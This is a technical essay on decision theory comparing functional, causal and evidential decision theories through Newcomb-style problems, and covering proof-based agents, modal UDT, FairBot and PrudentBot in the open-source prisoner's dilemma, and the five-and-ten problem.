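FDT is supposed to keep the correlations that matter and ignore the rest. The traditional test is the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance of getting the cancer, and smoking does not cause it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't tell whether she has the lesion.

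If the smokers are exactly the people with the lesion, the probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking has no effect on whether she has the lesion.

To apply FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares first have to specify how the lesion influences a choice. They suppose that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it value smoking at −$1. These preferences give rise to two decision functions, and the lesion determines which of them controls the agent's body. Let p be the prior probability that she has the lesion, and let q be the probability that the function of a person without the lesion returns "smoke". The two outputs of the smoking-lover's function are worth:

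Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 comes from the 1% chance of escaping cancer with the lesion, and the $990,000 from the 99% chance of escaping it without the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000p more than refraining, whatever q is. If p is one half and q is zero, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining is worth $500,000.

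FDT treats Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differently because only the prediction depends on what the agent's function returns. The predictor worked out that output, so an arrow runs from the function to the prediction. No arrow runs from the function to the cancer, which is not a response to anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by imagining a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments. The agent would gladly commit to one-boxing before the prediction is made, since this raises her chance of getting the million, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, since this does nothing for her chance of survival.

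The smoking lesion is a poor test of EDT, though, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. The agent must not know her own desires, because if she noticed her urge to smoke, she would already have the evidence that smoking provides. And if everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would not exist. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The blackmail problem in which an EDT agent pays for good news illustrates a similar point without these defects.

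### Six theories from two distinctions

FDT differs from CDT in which variable it sets and in how it treats observations, and MacDermott and colleagues separate these two differences. In their "mechanised" graphs, each ordinary node has a parent node that determines how it responds to its other parents. For the agent's act, this parent is the agent's decision rule.

A theory can be evidential, in which case it conditions on an option, or it can set the option in a graph. If the arrows stand for ordinary physical causation, the theory is causal. If they also stand for logical dependence, it is functional. The theory can also be updateful, evaluating acts after conditioning on the observation, or updateless, evaluating decision rules without doing so. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

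| Theory | How it evaluates an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and the observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act in a physical graph and conditions on the observation | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act in a logical graph and conditions on the observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
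| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the decision rule in a physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the decision rule in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

For simplicity, the classification treats FDT as choosing a whole decision rule, although Yudkowsky and Soares's formula chooses one response.

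Choosing a policy isn't enough by itself. An updateless CDT agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor based her prediction on the agent's decision rule, which makes the prediction a physical effect of that rule. But the agent defects against a twin. In the physical graph, the same source code causes both agents' policies. Setting the agent's own policy cuts that policy off from the source code and leaves the twin's policy unchanged. With the payoffs from the original dilemma, defecting then pays $1,000 more whatever the twin's chance of cooperating. Being updateless makes no difference in this game because the players observe nothing before they act.

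In the logical graph, the agent supposes that its source code yields a different policy wherever the code runs, so the twin's act changes too. An agent choosing for itself needs this graph, but a designer who writes the code for both twins doesn't, because the choice of code affects both twins through ordinary causation. Logical dependence alone isn't enough to make an agent take only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, where updateful FDT takes both.

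### Where the graph comes from

In every example so far, whoever posed the problem also supplied the graph. CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no equivalent explanation for subjunctive dependence. They call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate it. Soares and Levinstein also concede that FDT needs a more developed theory of logical counterfactuals to succeed.

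MacDermott and colleagues ask how each kind of agent could learn what it needs to know. An EDT agent could watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they did and how they fared. A CDT agent could run a randomised trial that assigned acts to such agents, and an updateless CDT agent could run one that assigned decision rules. No comparable experiment exists for FDT, because an experimenter cannot make a fixed function return a different output on the same input. They conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know.

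The gap affects Newcomb's problem, FDT's central example. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. It might go by nationality, for example, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. On the most natural reading, this is only a statistical correlation, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting a choice work like this, and that FDT would therefore recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that motivated it. If FDT's defenders say that the nationality-based guess does depend on the agent's function, nobody can check the claim, and MacAskill concludes that FDT is more of a "promissory note" than a theory.

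Abram Demski accepts part of this in the comments on MacAskill's essay, and thinks it isn't clear that the agent should take one box when the predictor is so crude. Demski also suggests that there may be a weak logical connection. Perhaps 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they reason about such problems, so that if one of them reasoned differently, the others in that 10% would too. That might or might not be enough to change the predictor's guess. This story is plausible, but there is no rule for deriving the 10% figure.

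MacAskill adds that a lesion could gradually become more like a predictor, and that at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Demski answers that any theory that maximises expected utility can switch on a tiny change when two options are nearly equal in value. Suppose an agent gives probability g to an arrow running from its function to a 99% accurate prediction. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if the arrow exists and worse by $1,000 if it doesn't, so the two options are equally good when g is 1/980, or about 0.1%, and the agent takes one box when g is higher. This answers the complaint about sudden jumps if the agent is uncertain about a real fact, but not if the agent knows every physical detail and there is still no fact about the arrow.

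Functions that are similar but not identical raise the same difficulty. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) gives the example of two successive versions of a language model. It is unclear whether one version's output would change if the other had returned something different. One repair is to use the probability of one output given the other, but, as the essay points out, this turns FDT into updateless EDT. Suppose that a gene makes people more likely to two-box, and that the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that your function returns "one-box" is then evidence that you lack the gene, so under the repaired theory you take one box even though nobody has modelled your reasoning. For the same reason, you also refuse to smoke in the lesion problem.

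That may be acceptable. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT also needs no theory of logical causation. Anyone who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to abandon the smoking lesion has less reason to insist on the graph. But updateless EDT still runs into division by zero if the agent can work out its own policy.

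### Which function is the agent computing?

An agent could have a complete theory of how functions depend on one another and still not know which physical systems compute its own function. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. For example, a foreign calculator might be identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. It might be returning the negative of the sum, in which case the two machines compute different functions. Or people in that country might use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, in which case the machines compute the same function in different notations.

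The physical machines are the same in either case, and MacAskill sees no deeper fact about which function they are "really" computing. If that is right, whether the predictor ran the agent's function depends on how someone chooses to read her symbols, so FDT's advice depends on that choice too.

The reversed signs are a smaller problem than this suggests. Both displays would change if the sum were different, whichever notation each uses, so a graph can have a single node for the sum with an arrow to each display. Similarly, a simulation that prints "two" to represent "one" can still depend on the agent's function. The agent needs to know how the predictor will act on the printout, but it doesn't have to decide whether the simulation and its own brain run "the same" algorithm.

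A more general form of the objection still applies. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from a system's physical states to the states of a computation. Many such mappings are possible, so many systems may count as running many different algorithms. MacAskill imagines that some process in the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm. An agent who supposes that the algorithm has a different output would then have to suppose a different economy as well as a different prediction, and the difference in the economy would affect the comparison of one-boxing and two-boxing for no good reason.

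Demski calls this "obviously a big challenge" and agrees that a successful account must not have such results. Demski's defence is partly that a Bayesian's probabilities for a decision problem are already subjective, and logical counterfactuals might be subjective too, although less indeterminacy is still better. Demski also argues that anyone who thinks of minds as computations already needs facts about which computations a physical system runs, for instance to tell whether an organism is suffering. This gives other people a reason to want the missing account without supplying it.

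### Supposing that a function returns something else

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and published his main objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Several concern step 2 of the procedure, where the agent supposes that a function has an output it mathematically cannot have.

Schwarz raises the familiar problem that a false premise implies every conclusion, so the agent could conclude both that two-boxing leaves box B empty and that it leaves a million in the box. Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent, because the agent is presumably still certain of the axioms of arithmetic while it makes the supposition, and the axioms imply that the supposition is false. Incoherence would also undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation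 from conditions on preference and belief, applies to FDT. Finally, Schwarz asks whether the function's outputs in other problems would stay the same if it returned something else in one problem. If they wouldn't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

The graph avoids the first of these worries because the "do" operation sets the function's output, updates the nodes downstream of it, and derives nothing else, so it can't produce a contradiction from the axioms. But this works only because the graph leaves out the steps of the function's calculation. If each step had its own node, setting the output would leave those steps unchanged, and the last line of the calculation would no longer follow from the one before. Someone has to decide which mathematical facts to include, which is again the problem of where the graph comes from.

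Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals. They consider this a technical problem because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and because an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an agent that can read its own code may know what it will return.

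Schwarz suggests instead supposing something untrue but possible: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A." *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Kocurek 2024) develops this idea, although Kocurek favours CDT. In "My decision algorithm returns A", the phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to whichever algorithm the agent has, and the agent might have had a different one. The supposition is impossible only if the agent is certain which function it runs and holds that fixed. Few people are certain of this, so the problem rarely arises for humans. It can arise for an artificial agent with access to its source code, the kind of agent FDT was intended for.

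Kocurek finds that this version still takes one box in Newcomb's problem and still smokes in the lesion problem, but does not test it on the twin dilemma. There, a prisoner defects, as updateless CDT does, unless supposing that she has a different algorithm also changes her twin's algorithm.

For agents that do know their own function, Kocurek proposes keeping the probabilities coherent by treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's symbols mean. The laws of probability then apply to the theorist's own symbols, whose meanings stay fixed. The agent still has to know which reinterpretations are reasonable. Kocurek says this depends on context and suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which graphs work best.

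Demski argues that the other theories can't escape the problem. If physics is ultimately mathematics, then a CDT agent's suppositions about physical acts are also suppositions about mathematics, and an EDT agent needs an answer for cases where it can prove what it will do. Demski grants that the difficulty would seem damning to FDT if some other approach could avoid it. Schwarz thinks CDT does avoid it. When a CDT agent considers taking one box, it can consider a situation in which its decision function returns "one-box", and it doesn't have to hold the function's actual output fixed.

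Some defenders are now working on more definite versions of FDT. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) grants that FDT is under-defined and proposes a variant meant to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections. An older alternative replaces the hand-drawn graph with a search for proofs of what would follow from each of the agent's possible outputs. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses this approach alongside the graphical method.

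## Evaluating a choice by proving what follows from it

In FDT, someone has to draw the graph's arrow from the agent's function to a prediction. A proof-based agent instead derives this connection from source code. It treats the world as a program that contains the agent, and it searches for proofs of what that program would return if the agent took each action.

### The world as a program

Let U() be a program that computes everything the agent cares about and returns the resulting utility. Somewhere in its code, U() calls A(), the agent's own program. Neither program takes an input, so each returns a single fixed value. A() has the source code of both programs, and it chooses in three steps:

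1. For each available action a, search for a PA proof of a sentence of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", where u is some number.
2. Record the u found for each action.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor can be written as a program of a few lines, adapted here from Vladimir Slepnev's in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent returns 1 to take only box B and 2 to take both boxes.

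```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    box_B = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    return box_B if choice == 1 else box_B + 1000
```

To evaluate one-boxing, suppose A() = 1. The first line of the program then sets the prediction to 1, and the second puts $1,000,000 in box B. The third line sets the choice to 1, so the last line returns 1,000,000. Each of these steps is a simple deduction in PA, so PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000". Now suppose A() = 2. The prediction is 2, box B is empty, the choice is 2, and U() returns 0 + 1,000. So PA also proves "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". The agent compares the two figures and returns 1.

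Neither proof uses any of the code inside A(), only the fact that the expression "A()" stands for the same number both times. A CDT agent would hold the prediction at 1, change the choice to 2 and expect $1,001,000, but no value of A() makes this program return 1,001,000.

The predictor's copy of the agent can be written differently from the original. If the first line called a different program B(), and PA could prove that B() = A(), the rest of the argument would stay the same. Soares and Fallenstein see this as a major advantage, because the designer needs no separate method for finding the agent's copies in the world. If PA can establish how a copy affects the payoff, some proof includes that effect.

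### An agent with a halting oracle

The three steps don't specify how long to search. Slepnev objects to a length limit because it is an arbitrary constant that U() doesn't determine. But without a limit, the agent could search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. It could also stop at a spurious proof, one that is valid only because the agent doesn't take the action it describes.

Slepnev's solution, based on an idea developed with Nesov, is to give the agent a halting oracle. This is a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this. A program that searches for a proof of P stops exactly when P has a proof, so the oracle can tell the agent whether P is provable. The new agent works as follows:

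1. If PA proves that A() ≠ a for some action a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a number u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

In the first step, which Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe", the agent takes any action that PA proves it won't take. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then it cannot rule out any of the agent's actions, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would make the agent take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The step therefore never takes effect.

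This is enough to show that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. As before, PA proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000. If PA also proved that one-boxing yields $42, it would prove that A() = 1 implies two different values of U(), and hence that A() ≠ 1. But PA cannot prove that A() ≠ 1. The agent therefore finds exactly one amount for each action, and it returns 1.

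The argument relies on the soundness of PA, which PA cannot prove. A designer who trusts PA can follow the argument and predict what the agent will do, but the agent cannot derive that prediction in PA. Slepnev considers this a strength because the agent can still compare its possible actions, even though it is part of a deterministic world.

The agent is guaranteed to take the best action only if PA proves a utility for every action, and it has no answer if PA proves none for some action. Slepnev extends the result to a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs. According to a comment under the post, there is "no foothold at all" for players with different payoffs.

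### Modal UDT

No computer can run a program that calls a halting oracle, but one can sometimes calculate what such a program would do. Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate the agent and its world into provability logic, a small formal language in which □P means "PA proves P" and whose central principle is Löb's theorem.

Take an agent that can receive a utility of 10 or 5. It takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Write a for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the utility is 10". With ↔ for "if and only if", the agent's code becomes

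a ↔ □(a → u).

The code of the world supplies another formula. If action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5, then u ↔ a. Replacing u by a gives

a ↔ □(a → a).

PA certainly proves "if a, then a", so a is true. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

Now suppose that action 2 pays 10 instead, so that u ↔ ¬a, where ¬ means "not". The sentence "if a, then not a" is equivalent to "not a", which leaves

a ↔ □¬a.

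The agent takes action 1 exactly if PA proves that it doesn't. Substitution can't simplify this further, but a mechanical method based on the work of the logician Saul Kripke can evaluate such formulas. It calculates truth values at levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □P counts as true if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □P is true there. The values eventually stop changing, and the final value is the correct one.

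For a ↔ □¬a, the method makes a true at level 0. At level 1 and every higher level, a is false because ¬a was false at level 0. The agent therefore takes action 2, which again yields 10.

The method works because the agent's formula mentions a and u only inside □. In provability logic, a formula of this kind has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. The restriction also makes intuitive sense, because an agent cannot run the world it lives in and has to reason about it instead. The world can run the agent, however, so a may appear outside □ in the formula for u.

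Modal UDT extends this agent to any finite number of actions and outcomes. For each outcome, from best to worst, it goes through the actions in order and checks whether its theory proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which there is such a proof, or a default action if there is none.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this search with a variant of Counterfactual Blackmail, the market-crashing virus problem. The possible losses are zero, $100 million and $150 million. The agent first looks for a proof that a policy of paying leads to zero loss. There isn't one, since the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It then looks for a proof that a policy of refusing leads to zero loss. The researcher's copy of the agent would also refuse, so the researcher would not release the virus, and PA can prove this. The agent therefore adopts the policy of refusing.

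### When modal UDT gets the best possible outcome

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does as well as any agent could on a given problem if the problem is provably fair and the agent searches for proofs in a theory that is sound and strong enough for the problem. A problem is provably fair if PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

In a provably fair problem, each action i has a single outcome, f(i). The simplest suitable T is PA plus an axiom for each action i that states the true value of f(i), the outcome an agent gets if it always takes action i. Let w be the best of these outcomes, and let b be the first action on the agent's list that leads to w. The proof has two steps.

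- T proves "if the agent takes b, the outcome is w". If the agent takes b, it does the same as an agent that always takes b. By fairness the two get the same outcome, and the axioms give that outcome as w. The search will therefore stop here if it hasn't stopped earlier.
- Suppose the search stops earlier, on a proof that some action c leads to an outcome v at least as good as w. The agent then takes c. Because T is sound, the sentence it proved is true, so the agent really does get v. No outcome is better than w, so v must be equally good.

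The agent gets the best available outcome in both cases. The second step also shows why it doesn't need to play chicken. A false promise about c cannot mislead the agent, because acting on the promise would make its condition true, and the promised outcome would then have to follow.

A T built in this way already contains the answer, so the theorem is less impressive than it sounds. In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein weakens the requirement. On a provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory that provability logic can express, if T can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. A comment on the post simplifies this further, since T needs no special axioms for each problem, only a sufficiently strong assumption of consistency. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds that PA+1 is consistent,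 and so on. For any such problem and rival, some theory in this sequence is strong enough.

An example shows why the extra strength can matter. Suppose action 1 pays $100 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, while action 2 always pays $10. The problem is provably fair, since the payoff depends only on the action and a fixed mathematical fact. An agent that searches for proofs in PA, starting with action 1, finds no proof that action 1 pays $100, because PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it takes the $10. The same agent using PA+1 finds the proof and gets $100.

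The theorem allows T to depend on the problem, but a designer normally has to choose T before knowing which problems the agent will face. For any fixed T, there is a provably fair problem on which modal UDT does badly.

"Best possible" also means best given how the rest of the world is programmed. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, between a human and a proof-based agent that can simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent proves that the human writes 9, so it writes 1, which is the best response to 9, and receives $1 while the human receives $9.

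### Cooperation between programs that are not copies

In the twin dilemma, both players run the same code, but proofs can also support cooperation between different programs. In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, each player is a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

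The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, but an extra comment in one of two copies is enough to make both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with program X if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

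Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev was the first to prove. This is less obvious because each cooperates only after proving that the other does, so it may seem that neither can go first and both will defect. Let the two FairBots be separate programs, perhaps in different programming languages. Let P be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let Q be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

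1. From the code of the two programs, PA proves □Q → P and □P → Q.
2. A proof of "P and Q" would yield a proof of P and a proof of Q.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if 'P and Q' is provable, then P and Q".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "P and Q". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof depends on what the programs do, not how they are written. Barasz and colleagues show that the two FairBots don't even have to search for proofs in the same theory. One can use PA+1 while the other uses PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, because PA's proofs are valid in both.

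No matching proof shows that the two FairBots defect, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default. A program with the opposite rule, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, defects against itself by the same argument with the two actions exchanged. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the formerly open problem of what happens when versions of the two programs with equal limits on proof length play each other. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

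The optimality theorem for modal UDT does not cover games against FairBot, because FairBot responds to whether PA can prove that its opponent cooperates, not whether it actually does. A program that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent does cooperate, but PA cannot prove this, so FairBot defects against it. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates. The two programs take the same action and get different outcomes, so the problem is not provably fair.

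### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever its opponent does. FairBot therefore gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real flaw, and they warn against assuming that every CooperateBot deserves a reward. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't, so the person could say it "cooperated", but nobody thinks this is a reason to reward the virus by spreading it.

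PrudentBot, their improved program, cooperates with X if two things hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the test involving DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests. With the payoffs above, the programs earn the following amounts:

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
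|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs the stronger theory, PA+1, to cooperate with itself. It cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves from DefectBot's code that it defects, so PA could also prove that it cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. Proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, which is an axiom of PA+1 but cannot be proved in PA. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, two PrudentBots would each fail to prove that the other defects against DefectBot, and both would defect. With PA+1 for the DefectBot test, each passes it. The remaining test is FairBot's condition, and by Löb's theorem both meet it and cooperate.

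To cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot, a program must also check how its opponent treats a third program. If a program considers only what PA proves about its opponent's action towards it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both.

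No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot, and PrudentBot earns 1. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they leave open whether a useful definition of the best program could exclude such cases.

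FairBot and PrudentBot look for proofs of what the opponent does, whereas the agent A() looks for proofs of what follows from its own action. A program in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) is closer to A(), because it cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. When two players both use this program, they cooperate, and neither could gain by switching to a different one.

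### Cooperation with a limit on proof length

These programs may search forever, so none of them could play a real game. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a FairBot that always stops, because it considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do if k were very large. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

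Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't settle the question, because it concerns proofs of any length. A proof that two limited FairBots cooperate is useless to them if it is too long for either to find. Critch therefore proves a version of the theorem that keeps track of length. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose that the theory proves, for every k,

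□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where the length limit f(k) grows fast enough as k increases. Then there is some threshold beyond which the theory proves p(k) for every k.

To apply this, let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. So the two programs cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

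The theorem works because the required proof grows much more slowly than the limit k. Löb's argument combines a few proofs and includes a step in which the theory verifies one of its own proofs. Combining proofs adds a fixed number of characters, and writing k takes about log k characters. Critch expects the verification step to lengthen a proof by no more than a constant factor in a well-designed system. The total proof length is then roughly proportional to log k, while the programs can search proofs up to length k.

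Critch extends the result to programs that are not copies of each other. Any two programs cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates, and if both have large enough limits on proof length. Each program must allow longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer, because the proof has to refer to that code.

A defender of CDT might object that one of the FairBots is making a mistake by cooperating. If the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither answer can affect the other, so printing "defect" would seem to earn 3 instead of 2. Critch replies that no program ever earns 3 against FairBot. A program that would print "defect" is a different program, and FairBot would have found no proof that it cooperates.

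Nobody knows how large k has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and says that with an explicit bound, the argument would show how large a k is enough, not only that some k is. Levine also points to a gap in Critch's proof. The proof requires the theory itself to establish that one length eventually exceeds another, and someone still has to show that a specific system does this. Duclaux and colleagues have since chosen a specific proof system and formalised the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their checked results include a proof that two limited FairBots cooperate when k is large.

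### What proof adds to the graph and what it costs

A proof-based agent can resolve several disputes about FDT's graph once it has a program for the world. In MacAskill's example, the predictor goes by the agent's nationality, so the line of code that sets the prediction refers to nationality and does not call A(). The contents of box B are therefore the same whichever action the agent supposes it takes, and PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. If the predictor instead runs a copy of the agent, PA proves that one-boxing pays more. Neither proof requires a judgment about whether the connection between agent and predictor is close enough to deserve an arrow in the graph.

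The agent also doesn't have to decide whether two systems compute "the same" function. Suppose the predictor's simulation returns −A(), and the predictor reads −1 as "one-box". The program for the world includes both steps, so the contents of the box can be derived in PA from the value of A().

The proof-based agent needs an exact program for the world, including the predictor, and FDT's critics could ask where that program comes from. A description of the world in terms of particles would not contain "A()" explicitly. PA might still be able to prove how the particles' behaviour depends on A(), but the proof would have to identify a computation among the physical details. With the graph, whoever draws it has to identify that computation, whereas the proof-based agent relies on its proof search to do so.

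Uncertainty is another difficulty, because the agent looks for proofs of definite results and in most real situations nobody can prove what will happen. When the probabilities are known, U() can return an expected utility instead of a payoff. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, PA would then prove the same expected values that FDT gets from its graph. But someone has to write every relevant probability into U(). Soares and Fallenstein also note that PA may be too weak when other agents are searching for proofs about this one.

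The biggest drawback is the amount of computation required. Without a limit on proof length, the agent needs an oracle that nobody can build. Even with a limit, checking every possible text in turn is infeasible. If the language has 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 characters. A clever theorem prover would skip nearly all of them, but it isn't guaranteed to find the proof it needs before the agent has to act.

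Simulation can take much less computation when the opponent is another program. Levine describes programs that usually simulate their opponent and respond to the result, but occasionally act without simulating. Suppose a program cooperates without simulating with 5% probability, and otherwise copies what its simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, the chain of nested simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies that choice.

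FDT's calculation on a small graph takes a few multiplications, and the agent can use rough probabilities if it lacks exact ones. A proof search that stops early may have found nothing, leaving the agent no better informed about its options than when it started.

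## False conclusions about actions the agent will not take

The agent can fall back on a default action when its proof search finds nothing. It does worse if it finds a valid proof that the better option is worthless and acts on that proof.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant write this as two short programs. The world, U(), returns whatever the agent, A(), returns. A() spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

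"if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

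1. Suppose that P has a proof. The search finds it, and because 5 is greater than 0, A() returns 5.
2. U() then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
3. "A() = 10" is false. A false premise implies every conclusion, so the second half of P is also true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning from the code of the two programs, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

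The proof of P is spurious, because its claim about the $10 bill holds only if the agent doesn't take that bill. PA also proves the sensible claim "if A() = 10, then U() = 10". The two claims are consistent, and together they imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is true. Further reasoning won't correct the mistake, and experience won't either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never finds out what it is worth.

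The same use of Löb's theorem leads two FairBots to cooperate, but here the proof triggers the wrong action. Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length also applies, so a large time limit doesn't prevent the error.

People can hold equally strange beliefs about what they won't do. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm because the $5 still looks like the worse choice, whereas the program's strange belief is about the better option. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show how little anyone understands about evaluating an action, even when the agent knows everything about its world, and not because they worry that future machines will be unable to pick the larger bill.

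### How the order of search matters

The agent above treats the bills unequally, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. A more even-handed agent would record a payoff for each bill and take the bill with the higher one, but its choice can depend on which payoffs it tests first. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows this for an agent with a halting oracle. For each bill, this agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves.

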